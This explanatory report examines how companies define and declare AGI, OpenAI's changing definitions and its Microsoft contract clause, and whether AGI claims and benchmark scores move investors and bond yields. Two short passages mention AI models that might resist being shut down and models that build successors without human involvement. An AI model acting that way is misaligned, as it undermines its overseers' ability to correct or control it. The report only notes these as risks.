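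Forecasters' predictions could also help, if they make them before the result is known. The institute's panel forecasts both benchmark scores and the arrival of AGI. Suppose members who expect AGI early had put the chance of a 33% score on LiveCodeBench Pro by 2026 at 20%, and members who expect it late had put it at 10%. That score would then be twice as likely under the early group's view, a ratio of 2 in its favour. If both groups had said 10%, the ratio would be 1, and the score would be a surprise about programming but shouldn't change anybody's date for AGI. This assumes that each group's predictions follow from its view of AGI, but some people may simply be better at guessing scores.

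The ratio for one score also depends on which other scores the forecaster has already taken into account. Five results, each with a ratio of 1.2, would raise her forecast from 40% to 62% if they were independent. But models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, so the first result already provides most of the information in the fifth, and her forecast should stay much closer to the 44% she would reach after one result.

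## How have companies changed what they call AGI?

AI companies write their own definitions of AGI and can change them while they build it, whereas people who run surveys can give every participant the same definition. OpenAI alone has used at least three definitions.

### From a charter to a contract

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". To qualify, a system has to work largely on its own and beat people, not just match them. OpenAI didn't specify which people, or whether to measure "most" work in jobs, hours or wages. The choice of measure could matter a lot, because an hour of surgery costs far more than an hour of cleaning.

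The charter also promised that if another safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. A looser definition of AGI would make it easier for a rival to qualify for that help, so OpenAI had some reason to keep the definition strict.

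OpenAI also used a shorter definition on its website. *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans" and doesn't mention autonomy or paid work. A system that answers hard questions well but can't run a project might meet this definition but not the charter's.

Neither wording is precise enough for a contract, but OpenAI needed a definition for its agreement with Microsoft. Under that agreement, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026) traces its history in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. When Microsoft invested in 2019, OpenAI spoke only of licensing some "pre-AGI technologies". In December 2024, the news site The Information reported that a 2023 agreement had a more concrete test. OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems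 could generate about $100 billion in profit, the maximum to which its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled.

The $100 billion profit test is a strange definition of intelligence, because even a narrow product like the iPhone can earn billions, and a brilliant system might earn little if a competitor gave away something just as good. It makes more sense as a contract term. Microsoft was one of the investors waiting for those profits, so the threshold protected it from losing the technology before it could recoup its investment. Hanna and Bender (2025) argue in *The Myth of AGI* that definitions of AGI mainly suit the economic arrangements of the people trying to build it, and the $100 billion test is their best example.

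In October 2025, the two companies changed the procedure. OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI that it made. Less now depended on the verdict, because Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032 even if AGI arrived sooner. But AGI would still end three things:

- OpenAI's payments of a share of its revenue to Microsoft
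- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology
- Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last through 2030.

OpenAI therefore stood to gain from an early verdict that AGI had been reached, and Microsoft from a late one. Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI, so it would have recovered through its shares at most about 27 cents of every dollar that OpenAI stopped paying it.

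The panel was an improvement because it took the final decision away from the company that would profit from it. But OpenAI's announcement didn't name the panel's members or give a definition for them to apply. In February 2026, the companies said the contractual definition was unchanged, though outsiders knew it only from The Information's report.

Two months later, the clause apparently disappeared. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership*, the payments continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap, and Microsoft's licence is no longer exclusive. Microsoft published the same terms. Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that analyses Microsoft, conclude that the AGI clause is gone. Neither company has said so explicitly, but the wording is hard to read any other way.

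### Executives who avoid the word

The day before the new terms came out, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, published a new statement of the company's principles. It mentions AGI twice, compared with 12 times in the charter, according to Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*. Euronews' *OpenAI just changed its principals* (2026) reports that in the statement, OpenAI asks society to deal with "each successive level of AI capability".

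Talking about levels lets companies avoid drawing a single line between AGI and everything before it. Any such line would be somewhat arbitrary because AI systems improve unevenly, as GPT-5's scores showed. But without a set threshold, nobody can hold a company to one.

Altman has also questioned whether "AGI" is a useful term. Aguilera Briones points out that Altman's company meanwhile kept raising money on the promise of building it. These positions can be consistent, since someone can dislike a vague word and still want to build what it loosely refers to. But Altman has kept using the term. According to an opinion column on NDTV, he said in late 2025 that AGI "kinda went whooshing by" and added, "Okay, fine, we built AGIs".

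Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has long preferred other terms to AGI. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* he wrote about "powerful AI", and more recently he has warned of "full recursive self-improvement". Portfolio's *Állami szabályozást és közös védőkorlátokat sürgetnek a vezető AI-cégek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes this as a model building its successor without human involvement or understanding, and the successor doing the same. Amodei thinks this doesn't exist yet but could soon. It is a more specific event than AGI, and an inspector with access to a laboratory could probably tell whether it was happening. He wants governments to be able to halt training to prevent it, which would slow Anthropic's competitors but also bind Anthropic.

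On the *Dwarkesh Podcast* in early 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, dismissed companies' self-declared AGI milestones as benchmark hacking and said he would look for economic growth of about 10% a year instead. Growth on that scale would be very hard to fake. But it could come many years after the technology that caused it, as the gains from electricity did, so Nadella's standard would be useless as an early warning. Microsoft also had an interest in a late declaration of AGI, because at the time it could still have lost its rights when AGI was declared.

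Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind defines AGI strictly, as a machine with the full range of human cognitive abilities. The same NDTV column reports that he thinks others are loosening the definition and that fundraising is one cause of the hype. Google also benefits from a strict definition, because it makes a rival's claim easier to dismiss. However, DeepMind set out a demanding scheme long before Astra. Its "Levels of AGI" rates systems separately on how well and how broadly they perform, and it put the leading language models of the time at the lowest AGI level, "Emerging". Hassabis is therefore less likely to have chosen his definition to spoil OpenAI's launch.

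### What the people announcing AGI meant

In March 2026, the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, whether an AI that could start, grow and run a billion-dollar company on its own would count as AGI. Huang said he thought we had already achieved it. His standard was modest. R&D World describes it as an AI agent that creates an app worth a billion dollars, which goes viral for a while and then "kind of dies away". Huang put the chance of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

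Huang's standard doesn't require a system to be reliable. Suppose people run ten million agents, each with a one-in-a-million chance of creating a billion-dollar app. About ten will succeed, so by that standard AGI exists. Yet any particular agent will almost certainly fail, and nobody could use it to replace an employee. The system would fall far short of the definition in OpenAI's charter.

Around the same time, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said he was "basically 70 to 80% there". He expected AGI within the next couple of years, by which he roughly meant AI that could do almost any intellectual task people do on a computer, though it would still be much better at some than at others. This standard is broader than Huang's, but it leaves out physical work and sets no level of performance for each task.

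Brockman didn't base his percentage on any published test, and it isn't clear whether he meant that the technology was 70 to 80% complete or that he was 70 to 80% persuaded. His figure and GPT-5's AGI Score of 57% don't measure the same thing, so a line through 57% and 75%, which would reach 100% in about a year, isn't a valid forecast of AGI.

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which did very well on ARC-AGI-3. Brockman called it the beginning of the "AGI era" and said, "For me personally, I do think we're there". He thought people might eventually look back on this period as the time when AGI was created, potentially with Astra. Days later, Huang posted that "AGI has arrived". The AGI Society found that neither man had given a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* quotes Gary Marcus, who replied to Huang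 by complaining of "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat".

Both men's companies stood to gain. Nvidia had put $30 billion into OpenAI, which trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, and 400,000 more were to follow. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived again again* said Huang sounded both times as if he was just trying to sell more chips. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, but it no longer had the most direct incentive to declare AGI. Under its earlier terms with Microsoft, a formal declaration could have ended its payments to Microsoft, but the April 2026 terms had already made those payments independent of OpenAI's technology.

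Brockman could be right even though he has something to gain, and he knows things that outsiders don't. Within days of his remarks, OpenAI disclosed that an unreleased model, more capable than Astra, had produced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. If Brockman had seen that model work, this could have influenced his view of how close AGI was, but it would not show that Astra was AGI.

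Not everyone who popularised the term agrees with him. Ben Goertzel told Musser that he had been using Astra and that it was faster than him but did nothing he couldn't do himself. He also thought it lacked a creative spark. Under the charter's definition, speed might matter a lot, because a worker who does the same job in a tenth of the time is more valuable. How much Goertzel's observation counts against Astra therefore depends more on the definition than on the facts about Astra.

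### Who is moving the goalposts?

Companies have some good reasons to change an early definition. The test in OpenAI's charter has a problem that the company may not have noticed in 2018. When AI makes a kind of work very cheap, that work stops being economically valuable. If machines translated every document for almost nothing, translation would be a smaller part of the economy, and work that machines couldn't do would be a larger share of the valuable work that remained. AGI could therefore become harder to reach even as AI improved, with no change to the charter's wording.

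Aguilera Briones raises a different objection to economic definitions. A machine can replace a worker because it is cheap, without matching the worker's intelligence, and a machine could match human thinking in areas where nobody is paid to think. An economic definition may be right for forecasting jobs, but it doesn't measure intelligence directly.

Critics of the companies change their standards too. Musser recalls that the field redrew the boundary between human and machine to keep them apart after programs beat people at chess and Go, and did so again after chatbots appeared. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told him that many people now say "AGI" when they mean superintelligence, a system far beyond any human. By that definition, a machine as able as the best-educated adult would not qualify.

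Forrester accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts himself. Marcus helped to write the paper behind the AGI Score, but when Huang made his claim, Marcus turned to a list of ten tasks from a bet, some of which look more like tests of superintelligence. The accusation is partly unfair, because Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage made the bet at the end of 2024, ten months before the AGI Score and 20 months before Astra. Marcus didn't invent a harder test after a model had passed an easier one, but he did choose the harder of two available standards.

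People have also long asked for more than good answers on a screen. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* reports that in 1970 computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. In the "coffee test", which people often attribute to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a machine has to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. Brockman's focus on what people do with a computer is a newer restriction.

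Aguilera Briones offers a sensible way to tell a fair revision from a moved goalpost. Whoever writes a definition should set the threshold in advance, record any changes, and apply them only to results that aren't yet known. ARC Prize openly moved from one version of its benchmark to the next and applied the change only to future results, although scores on the two versions aren't comparable. Huang had no written threshold, so nobody can say whether he changed it between March and September.

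### Comparing Astra with every test at once

A week after Astra's release, the AGI Society compared the model with a long list of tests that researchers have proposed over the decades. They include:

- Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation
- the Lovelace Test, in which a machine has to create something that its designers can't explain from its design
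- Nilsson's employment test, which concerns whether machines can do the jobs people do
- the Anytime Universal Intelligence Test, which measures how well an agent adapts to computer-generated environments and can compare agents that think at very different speeds.

It also drew on more recent measures, including METR's time horizons, DeepMind's levels and tests of robots and self-driving cars.

In its comparison, the AGI Society separated Astra's achievements from those of other models. For the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, it had evidence only from earlier GPT models. It did not credit Astra with the Navier–Stokes proof, because a different model generated it and Astra only helped to formalise and check it. Mathematicians also still had to examine the proof independently. The distinction matters because a company can make its technology look more general than it is by combining the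 achievements of several systems, none of which can do everything on the list.

But a set of tests can't show whether a system is AGI without a rule for combining the results. If passing any one test were enough, AGI would have arrived by 2025, when GPT-4.5 passed for a human in conversation. If a system had to pass them all, it would need a body, because one of the tests is making coffee. The AGI Society adopts neither rule. Its comparison is most useful for finding gaps in the evidence, since nobody had tested Astra for several of the abilities on the list. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher interviewed for Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, doubts there will ever be a single test, because of the "general" in the name.

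Marcus and Brundage list ten tasks and treat success on at least eight as strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. Many educated people can do some of the tasks, such as following the plot of a new film or learning the basics of an unfamiliar video game within hours. Others require professional skill, such as writing a legal brief without invented cases or 10,000 lines of bug-free code. Three require a Pulitzer-calibre book, an Oscar-calibre screenplay and a Nobel-calibre scientific discovery.

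A system can fail only two tasks and still pass, so it must complete at least one of the three prize-level tasks, which almost no human can do. Forrester is right that this is well beyond an ordinary educated adult's ability. On most definitions, then, failing the test is weak evidence that a system isn't AGI, but passing would be much stronger evidence that it is.

The forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI* quotes Marcus as writing, after Astra came out, that as far as he knew no AI had succeeded on any of the ten tasks. Some readers will find that harsh, because Astra learned the small games of ARC-AGI-3 very efficiently, and what it did with the Navier–Stokes proof resembles another of the tasks, turning mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. Marcus could reply that a commercial video game is far richer than an ARC puzzle, and that the proof task covers any proof in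 the literature, not one that OpenAI chose. The list's main weakness is that either position is arguable, since words like "engaging" and "Oscar-calibre" need a judge. Its main strength is that two people who expected opposite results agreed on the tasks before they knew what the models would do.

### Judging the definitions instead

Aguilera Briones takes a different approach in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* and rates definitions, not machines. The purpose is to find out whether a definition could support a public verdict that independent experts would accept. Each definition gets a mark of low, partial or high on five criteria:

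- **Testability:** can somebody turn the definition into a test whose outcome competent people would agree on?
- **Generality:** does it require breadth across very different areas, which a claimant can't narrow after seeing the results?
- **Autonomy:** does it make clear whether a system has to set its own goals, or whether answering prompts is enough?
- **Comparison:** does it specify which humans, or what other standard, the system has to match?
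- **Stability:** does a result mean the same thing over time, even after revisions?

A definition can get a high mark for autonomy without requiring it, as long as it states its position on autonomy. Aguilera Briones explains each mark in writing but doesn't add the marks up, because a total would hide the disagreements the framework is meant to reveal.

| Kind of definition | Testability | Generality | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability |
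|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outperforms people on tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Does most paid work (OpenAI's charter) | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Levels of ability (DeepMind) | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Psychometric (the AGI Score) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Learns new skills efficiently (ARC-AGI) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

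The psychometric definition does well because it builds on a century of work on human tests. Its ten domains come from a theory that predates the argument over AI, so a company can't quietly drop memory after its model scores zero on it. It also names its comparison group, the well-educated adult. It gets only partial marks for autonomy and stability. On autonomy, Hendrycks and colleagues don't say whether prompted answers are enough. On stability, graders can still choose the weights, the memory conditions and how to adapt human tests to machines.

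The high mark for testability seems generous, because the AGI Score leaves so much to the grader's judgement. Aguilera Briones warns that the mark reflects only whether the procedure is repeatable, and that a repeatable procedure may not measure the same ability in machines as in people. But nobody has yet published a second grading of GPT-5 to show that even the procedure is repeatable.

The framework also includes an unscored audit of who controls the definition: who wrote it, who profits from the verdict, who certifies the verdict, whether outsiders can check or appeal it, and who may change the rules. OpenAI wrote its charter's definition and can revise it internally, without a disclosed procedure. Psychologists with no stake in AI developed the theory behind the AGI Score, but the people who applied the theory to machines chose the tests and weights.

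It would have shown at once that September's claims had no definition to rate. Huang's March standard would do better, because a billion-dollar valuation is fairly easy to check and Fridman made clear in his question that the AI had to act by itself. But it would score badly on generality, since a single successful app is enough to meet it.

However, the framework can't settle a claim, and Aguilera Briones doesn't say it can. Someone who thinks the psychometric bar is too high can accept every mark in the table and still prefer an economic definition. The framework can only make that person argue for the preference openly. A second rater might also disagree with Aguilera Briones about the close cases.

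The ARC-AGI row shows that a high score doesn't guarantee that a system will be called AGI. When Aguilera Briones applied the framework, the best contest entry had solved only 24% of ARC-AGI-2's private puzzles, which counted as evidence against a claim that AGI had arrived. Astra has since come close to full marks on that benchmark, yet ARC Prize still doesn't call it AGI. Even if a definition comes with an excellent test, the people who wrote the test can reasonably decide that passing it isn't enough.

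Aguilera Briones acknowledges that a framework for forecasting would favour definitions tied to measurable trends, even if they made poor public standards. METR's time horizon, for example, would be a strange legal test for AGI, but it gives forecasters a number to track.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from November 2026, argues for limits on how far superintelligence should exceed human abilities. It suggests basing them partly on perplexity, which the company calls its closest approximation of "model IQ". Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as unsure about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Laboratories can calculate perplexity without human graders, and it has no pass mark for a model to reach. But the result depends on which text they use, and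 predicting text well is not the same as doing a job well. OpenAI wants to use perplexity alongside other evaluations to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards, so this isn't a new definition of AGI.

To settle a claim about AGI, the parties would have to agree on the definition, the judge and the consequences before they knew the result. Marcus and Brundage came close with their bet. Among companies, the closest attempt was the October 2025 agreement, in which two firms with opposing interests accepted an outside panel and had money at stake. They dropped it about four months before Brockman said he thought AGI was here.

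## Do AGI claims and test scores distort what investors expect?

Critics of the AI boom often treat three claims as one: that investors value AI companies partly because they expect AGI, that announcements and test scores strengthen this expectation, and that the expectation is wrong. Each claim needs its own evidence. If Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3 made investors expect AGI sooner and AGI does arrive sooner, the score made their expectations more accurate. If investors ignore AGI and buy shares because sales are growing, a misleading score does them little harm.

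### What investors are paying for

Anthropic gives the clearest view because it had to publish its accounts before selling shares to the public. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026) reports revenue of about $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, with second-quarter revenue nearly 15 times higher than a year earlier. In late October, some current and prospective investors valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, or 46 times its annualized first-half revenue. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic lays the groundwork for $300Bn IPO* (2025) reported that OpenAI was discussing a valuation of up to $1 trillion as early as December 2025.

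Investors could value Anthropic at 46 times its revenue without betting on AGI. Suppose they want a return of 10% a year, and that in five years Anthropic will keep 30% of its revenue as profit and sell for 25 times that profit. To justify a price of $1.5 trillion today, Anthropic would by then need revenue of about $320 billion a year, ten times the current rate. That means growing 58% a year, which would be extraordinary but is far below its recent pace, so an investor could expect it without thinking about AGI.

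Anthropic's valuation has also risen no faster than its sales. In December 2025 it was raising money at a valuation of more than $300 billion, and Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* puts its 2025 revenue at nearly $4.6 billion. By October 2026, its valuation was roughly five times higher and its annualised revenue about seven times higher. Both revenue figures are several months older than the valuations, so the comparison is rough, but sales growth could account for the whole increase. Sales growth doesn't explain why investors were already paying 65 times revenue in 2025, and belief in AGI may be part of the reason. The two explanations overlap, because an investor may expect sales to keep growing because she expects much more capable models.

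A week before the filing, investors valued Anthropic at about $2 trillion. The valuation fell after the company disclosed some financial details at an investor event. Company finances therefore seem to matter a lot to these investors, though AI shares in general were falling at the time.

A share-offering document shows what a company promises, but not why people buy its shares. Anthropic says in its document that it aims to build AI systems capable of reshaping the global economy. In a draft, it devoted about 80 of the 261 main pages to risks and only 48 to the business, and warned that models might resist being shut down. *Anthropic’s leaked IPO prospectus details steep losses, rapid growth* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also expressed a fear that AI could end humanity. These warnings suggest that Anthropic expects very powerful systems, but companies must disclose risks, and a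 long list helps protect them from lawsuits.

Sarma and colleagues quote Anthropic's 2025 prediction that powerful AI would emerge in late 2026 or early 2027, which is about when the company planned to sell shares. Anyone who believes the prediction has a reason to pay more for the shares. But nobody seems to have asked a representative sample of shareholders whether they believe it, or how much less they would pay if they didn't.

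Spending by the large technology firms is better evidence because it involves money, not just words. The five largest in the United States spent $380 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, and forecasts for 2026 were roughly double that, according to *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026). If the equipment lasts five years, the firms will need about $150 billion a year to recover what they spend in 2026. Wachter and Wachter build a model in which firms invest this much because they expect a rare boom in productivity. But a productivity boom doesn't require AGI, and the result assumes that firms invest in line with what they expect to earn.

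Sarma and colleagues treat this investment as an implicit forecast by companies with "skin in the game". They contrast it with the AI boom of the 1980s, whose most ambitious project, a knowledge base called Cyc, received roughly $500 million over a decade. The contrast is somewhat unfair because it compares one project with a whole industry. Sarma and colleagues also see problems with reading investment as a forecast. The firms that invest the most are often the ones that make the boldest claims about AGI, so their spending doesn't independently confirm their forecasts. A firm that thinks AGI is unlikely may still invest because it would be disastrous if a rival built it first. And a handful of very rich firms may have few other attractive ways to invest so much money.

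Despite this, their review rates the robustness of capital investment as "high", on a scale meant to reflect how independent a signal is. That rating seems to conflict with their point about circularity.

### Could interest rates reveal what investors believe?

Share prices don't clearly show whether investors expect AGI. AGI could raise a company's future profits, but rapid economic growth should also raise interest rates, which would make those profits worth less today. Fear of a catastrophe would also lower share prices. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, therefore look at real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates instead.

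Their argument starts from why people save. Someone who expects to be far richer in 20 years has less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. Someone who expects humanity to be extinct by then also has little reason to save. If enough people think either way, borrowers have to offer more interest to attract the savings that remain. Both hope and fear about AI should therefore push real rates up. A standard formula shows by how much:

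r = ρ + γg + m

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, g is the growth rate of consumption, m is the yearly chance of extinction, and γ is how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. If ρ is 1%, γ is 1 and m is zero, growth of 2% a year gives an interest rate of 3%. Growth of 30% a year, which Chow and colleagues use to define the good outcome from transformative AI, gives 31%. A 2% yearly chance of extinction would add two percentage points to either rate.

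When Chow and colleagues first made the argument in early 2023, real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were radically underestimating how soon it would come.

Low interest rates rule out less than this suggests. The table below applies the same formula to a 30-year bond, assuming growth is either 2% throughout or 2% for the first 20 years and 30% for the last ten.

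| Chance of 30% growth from year 20 | 30-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 25% | 3.9% |
| 50% | 5.1% |
| 100% | 12.3% |

A 10% chance of explosive growth hardly moves real interest rates because people buy safe bonds mainly for futures in which they will need the money. If growth explodes, everyone will be rich and the payout will matter little. Real rates also move by a few tenths of a percentage point for many other reasons, so it would be hard to tell from rates whether investors gave explosive growth a 10% chance or none. Low rates are good evidence only that investors don't think explosive growth is likely.

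Chow and colleagues support the theory with data from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, where higher real rates have tended to come before faster growth. They acknowledge that these are only correlations and that the data points aren't independent. They also find a link between growth expectations and real rates in other tests, including one based on surveys from 89 countries. But no country in modern times has grown by 30% a year for long, so applying the theory to growth that fast means extrapolating far beyond the data.

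Other economists question the theory itself. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" isn't really one thing. Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, has obtained opposite answers from two models. His *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) assumes that richer households will control more of the automated labour, and finds that this prospect substantially raises interest rates before the technology arrives. In his later paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. Households in that model hold different assets, and those who own safe bonds may miss out on the gains from AI.

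We can't infer when investors expect AGI from the level of interest rates if the same economist can predict either a large rise or a fall by changing the assumption about who benefits. Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026) describes a March 2026 podcast in which Halperin discussed why rates still didn't reflect Silicon Valley's growth expectations. A rise wouldn't be clear evidence either. Khaleej Times mentions rising bond yields in October 2026, but inflation or heavy borrowing to build data centres could also raise them.

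### What happened around model releases

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) provides the main evidence on whether AI news moves markets. The July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Andrews and Farboodi measured how yields on US government bonds changed from 15 trading days before each release to 15 after, and from 30 before to 30 after. A bond's yield is the yearly return a buyer gets, and it falls when the price rises.

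Yields fell around the model releases, on average by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Under the interest-rate argument, they should have risen if each release made people expect faster growth. The fall seems to have begun before the releases, possibly because some outsiders had early access to the models.

Andrews and Farboodi then sorted the releases by whether the median forecast moved earlier or later on Metaculus's question about the "first general AI system", the harder of its two AGI questions. It moved earlier around 17 releases and later around 13. To see whether chance could explain the results, they repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates from the same years. The table shows how often chance would produce a result at least as extreme, after a correction for testing many bonds at once.

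| Releases | 15 days either side | 30 days either side |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 4% | 13% |
| The 17 where the AGI forecast moved earlier | 0.7% | 4% |
| The 13 where it moved later | 98% | 74% |

The study by Andrews and Farboodi is the closest thing to direct evidence that expectations about AGI affect prices. It finds that the fall in yields is concentrated around the releases that made AGI look closer. This result has held up fairly well since the first version of the study, which covered only releases from 2023 and 2024. The 2025 releases point in the same direction, though less precisely.

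The result is still fragile. The longer windows total more than twice the number of trading days in the whole period, so most days fall within the windows of several releases. Andrews and Farboodi use a regression to separate the effects, but this works fully only if every release has the same effect. Silicon Valley Bank's collapse, four days before GPT-4 came out, also moved bond prices for reasons unrelated to AI. Dropping any single date makes little difference, but dropping certain sets of two or three makes the results statistically insignificant.

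The choice of models may matter too. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, added open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Yields rose by roughly 0.1 percentage points around the median open-weight release, and the combined effect of all releases was hard to distinguish from zero. He suggests markets may see a race between open and closed AI. Releases may instead have no consistent effect, since random movements split into groups will often show a rise in one group and a fall in another. Andrews and Farboodi say their own results stay similar when they add Meta and DeepSeek, whose leading models were open-weight.

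The study found little unusual movement in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, or in the shares of the chip maker Nvidia. This counts against the idea that each release makes investors much more enthusiastic about AI shares, but the test could easily miss a modest effect. If Nvidia's price typically moves 20% for unrelated reasons during the period studied around each release, the average over 30 releases would still vary by almost 4% through chance alone. Overlap between those periods increases this variation.

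Even if the fall in bond yields is real, it isn't clear what investors concluded. In the simplest model, each release lowered expected annual consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points, or about 1.5 points over all 30 releases. Investors who began by expecting about 2% growth would have ended up expecting about 0.5%, and it is hard to believe that improvements in AI made them so pessimistic. Alternatively, the fall could mean that each release lowered investors' estimate of the yearly chance of human extinction or limitless abundance by 0.098 percentage points, which seems equally odd as a response to news of progress toward AGI.

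Andrews and Farboodi also find these numbers surprisingly large and discuss other explanations:

- AI makes people who already own shares richer, while the people who buy safe bonds expect to have less to spend.
- The gains go to wealthy households, which save more of their money and so increase the demand for safe investments.
- Faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer, as Kung, Lustig and Paron propose in The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*.

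The price of insurance against an American government default mostly didn't move as the third explanation predicts. The data aren't enough to choose between the other two. Investors are using the research anyway. PIMCO's *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates* cites it in arguing that AI may be good for bonds over the medium term. PIMCO manages bond funds, and the evidence is less settled than its advice implies. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) note that Federal Reserve policymakers have also debated how AI will affect interest rates.

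Nobody seems to have done a similar study of benchmark scores or of claims that AGI has arrived. Scores, prices and users' first impressions arrive together when a model is released, so the bond study can't isolate the effect of the scores. It also ends in December 2025, before Astra's results and before Huang and Brockman said AGI was here.

Scores can give investors a false picture. Sarma and colleagues describe how Meta entered a public ranking with a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model tuned for conversational style, but released a substantially different version. We don't know whether anyone paid more for Meta's shares as a result.

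### Is it a bubble?

A bubble is a price far above what an asset will earn for its owners. The argument that AI is in a bubble starts with costs. Anthropic's operating loss in 2025 was more than $8 billion, and it spent at least $2.70 for every dollar of revenue. According to Business Today, two customers supplied nearly a quarter of that revenue, and many large customers have no long-term contract. Wachter and Wachter warn that the big technology firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow in line with their spending.

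Some of the money also returns to the companies that invested it. The Tech Portal reported that Microsoft and Nvidia would together invest more than $15 billion in Anthropic, which had promised to spend tens of billions on Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft can then count some of its own investment as revenue. Deals like this make demand look stronger than it would if all the money came from outside customers.

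The best evidence against a bubble is that many customers are paying. More than half of the Fortune 500 each spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic in the year to September 2026. Anthropic had expected revenue to reach an annual rate of about $26 billion during 2026, and its average rate in the first half of the year was already higher. Some of this spending may be experimental, since executives can get caught up in hype as easily as investors. But a company can pay for a coding assistant because it is useful, whatever it believes about AGI.

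Anthropic's filing shows a net loss of $80.7 billion, about five times its revenue (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). This is the most alarming number in the filing but also one of the least informative, because most of the loss came from bonds that can convert into Anthropic shares. When investors value the company more highly, the shares it may have to hand over are worth more, and Anthropic records the increase as a loss even though no cash has left the company. The high valuation therefore caused much of the loss, and a lower valuation could produce a gain.

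AI shares could be in a bubble whether or not AGI is near. Shareholders could lose money even if AGI arrived soon, for example if competition pushed prices down to cost. Many people who bought internet shares in 1999 lost their money, although the internet changed the economy. AI companies could also make huge profits from systems that nobody calls AGI. A crash would therefore be much better evidence about profits than about whether machines will reach human-level ability.

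The sell-off of October 2026 could have been the start of the hype cycle's slump or only a brief dip, and the two look the same at first. Anthropic was still worth $1.5 trillion, about five times as much as in December 2025. To test the cycle, a researcher would have to list technologies before knowing how they turned out, define a peak and a slump in advance, and count how many followed the pattern. Otherwise the researcher could easily remember the internet, which fits, and forget technologies that rose without a slump or disappeared after the first excitement. The evidence on valuations and bond yields contains no such count, so investors can't use it to estimate how likely a slump is or when one would come.

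### Forecasts that change what they predict

Sarma and colleagues point out that forecasts of AGI influence when it arrives. Optimistic forecasts attract money and talent, which may speed up development, and pessimistic ones may slow it down. Similarly, the chip industry adopted Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, as a baseline for planning. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because companies knew they would fall behind if they didn't keep pace with it.

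A company that says AGI is three years away can probably raise more money than one that says 30. Much of the money buys computing power, which helps the company build better models, and these make its forecast look more believable. Investors may then offer even more money.

A forecast can partly fulfil itself in this way and still be wrong. For example, an announcement might make investors expect AGI a year sooner, for no good reason, and attract money that brings AGI forward by 0.3 years. Investors would notice the faster progress and move their forecasts forward by another 0.3 years, which would attract more money and bring AGI forward by a further 0.09 years, and so on. AGI would eventually arrive about 0.43 years earlier than it otherwise would have, but forecasts would have moved by 1.43 years, so they would still be a year too early. Nobody knows the size of this effect. If each round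 of money brought AGI forward by as much as forecasts had just moved, the process would never settle.

A forecast that AGI will arrive soon can also delay it. If governments and companies act on Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown, for example, AGI will come later than he expected. So far the effect is hard to see. Business Today notes that Anthropic released its Opus 5.5 model despite his call.

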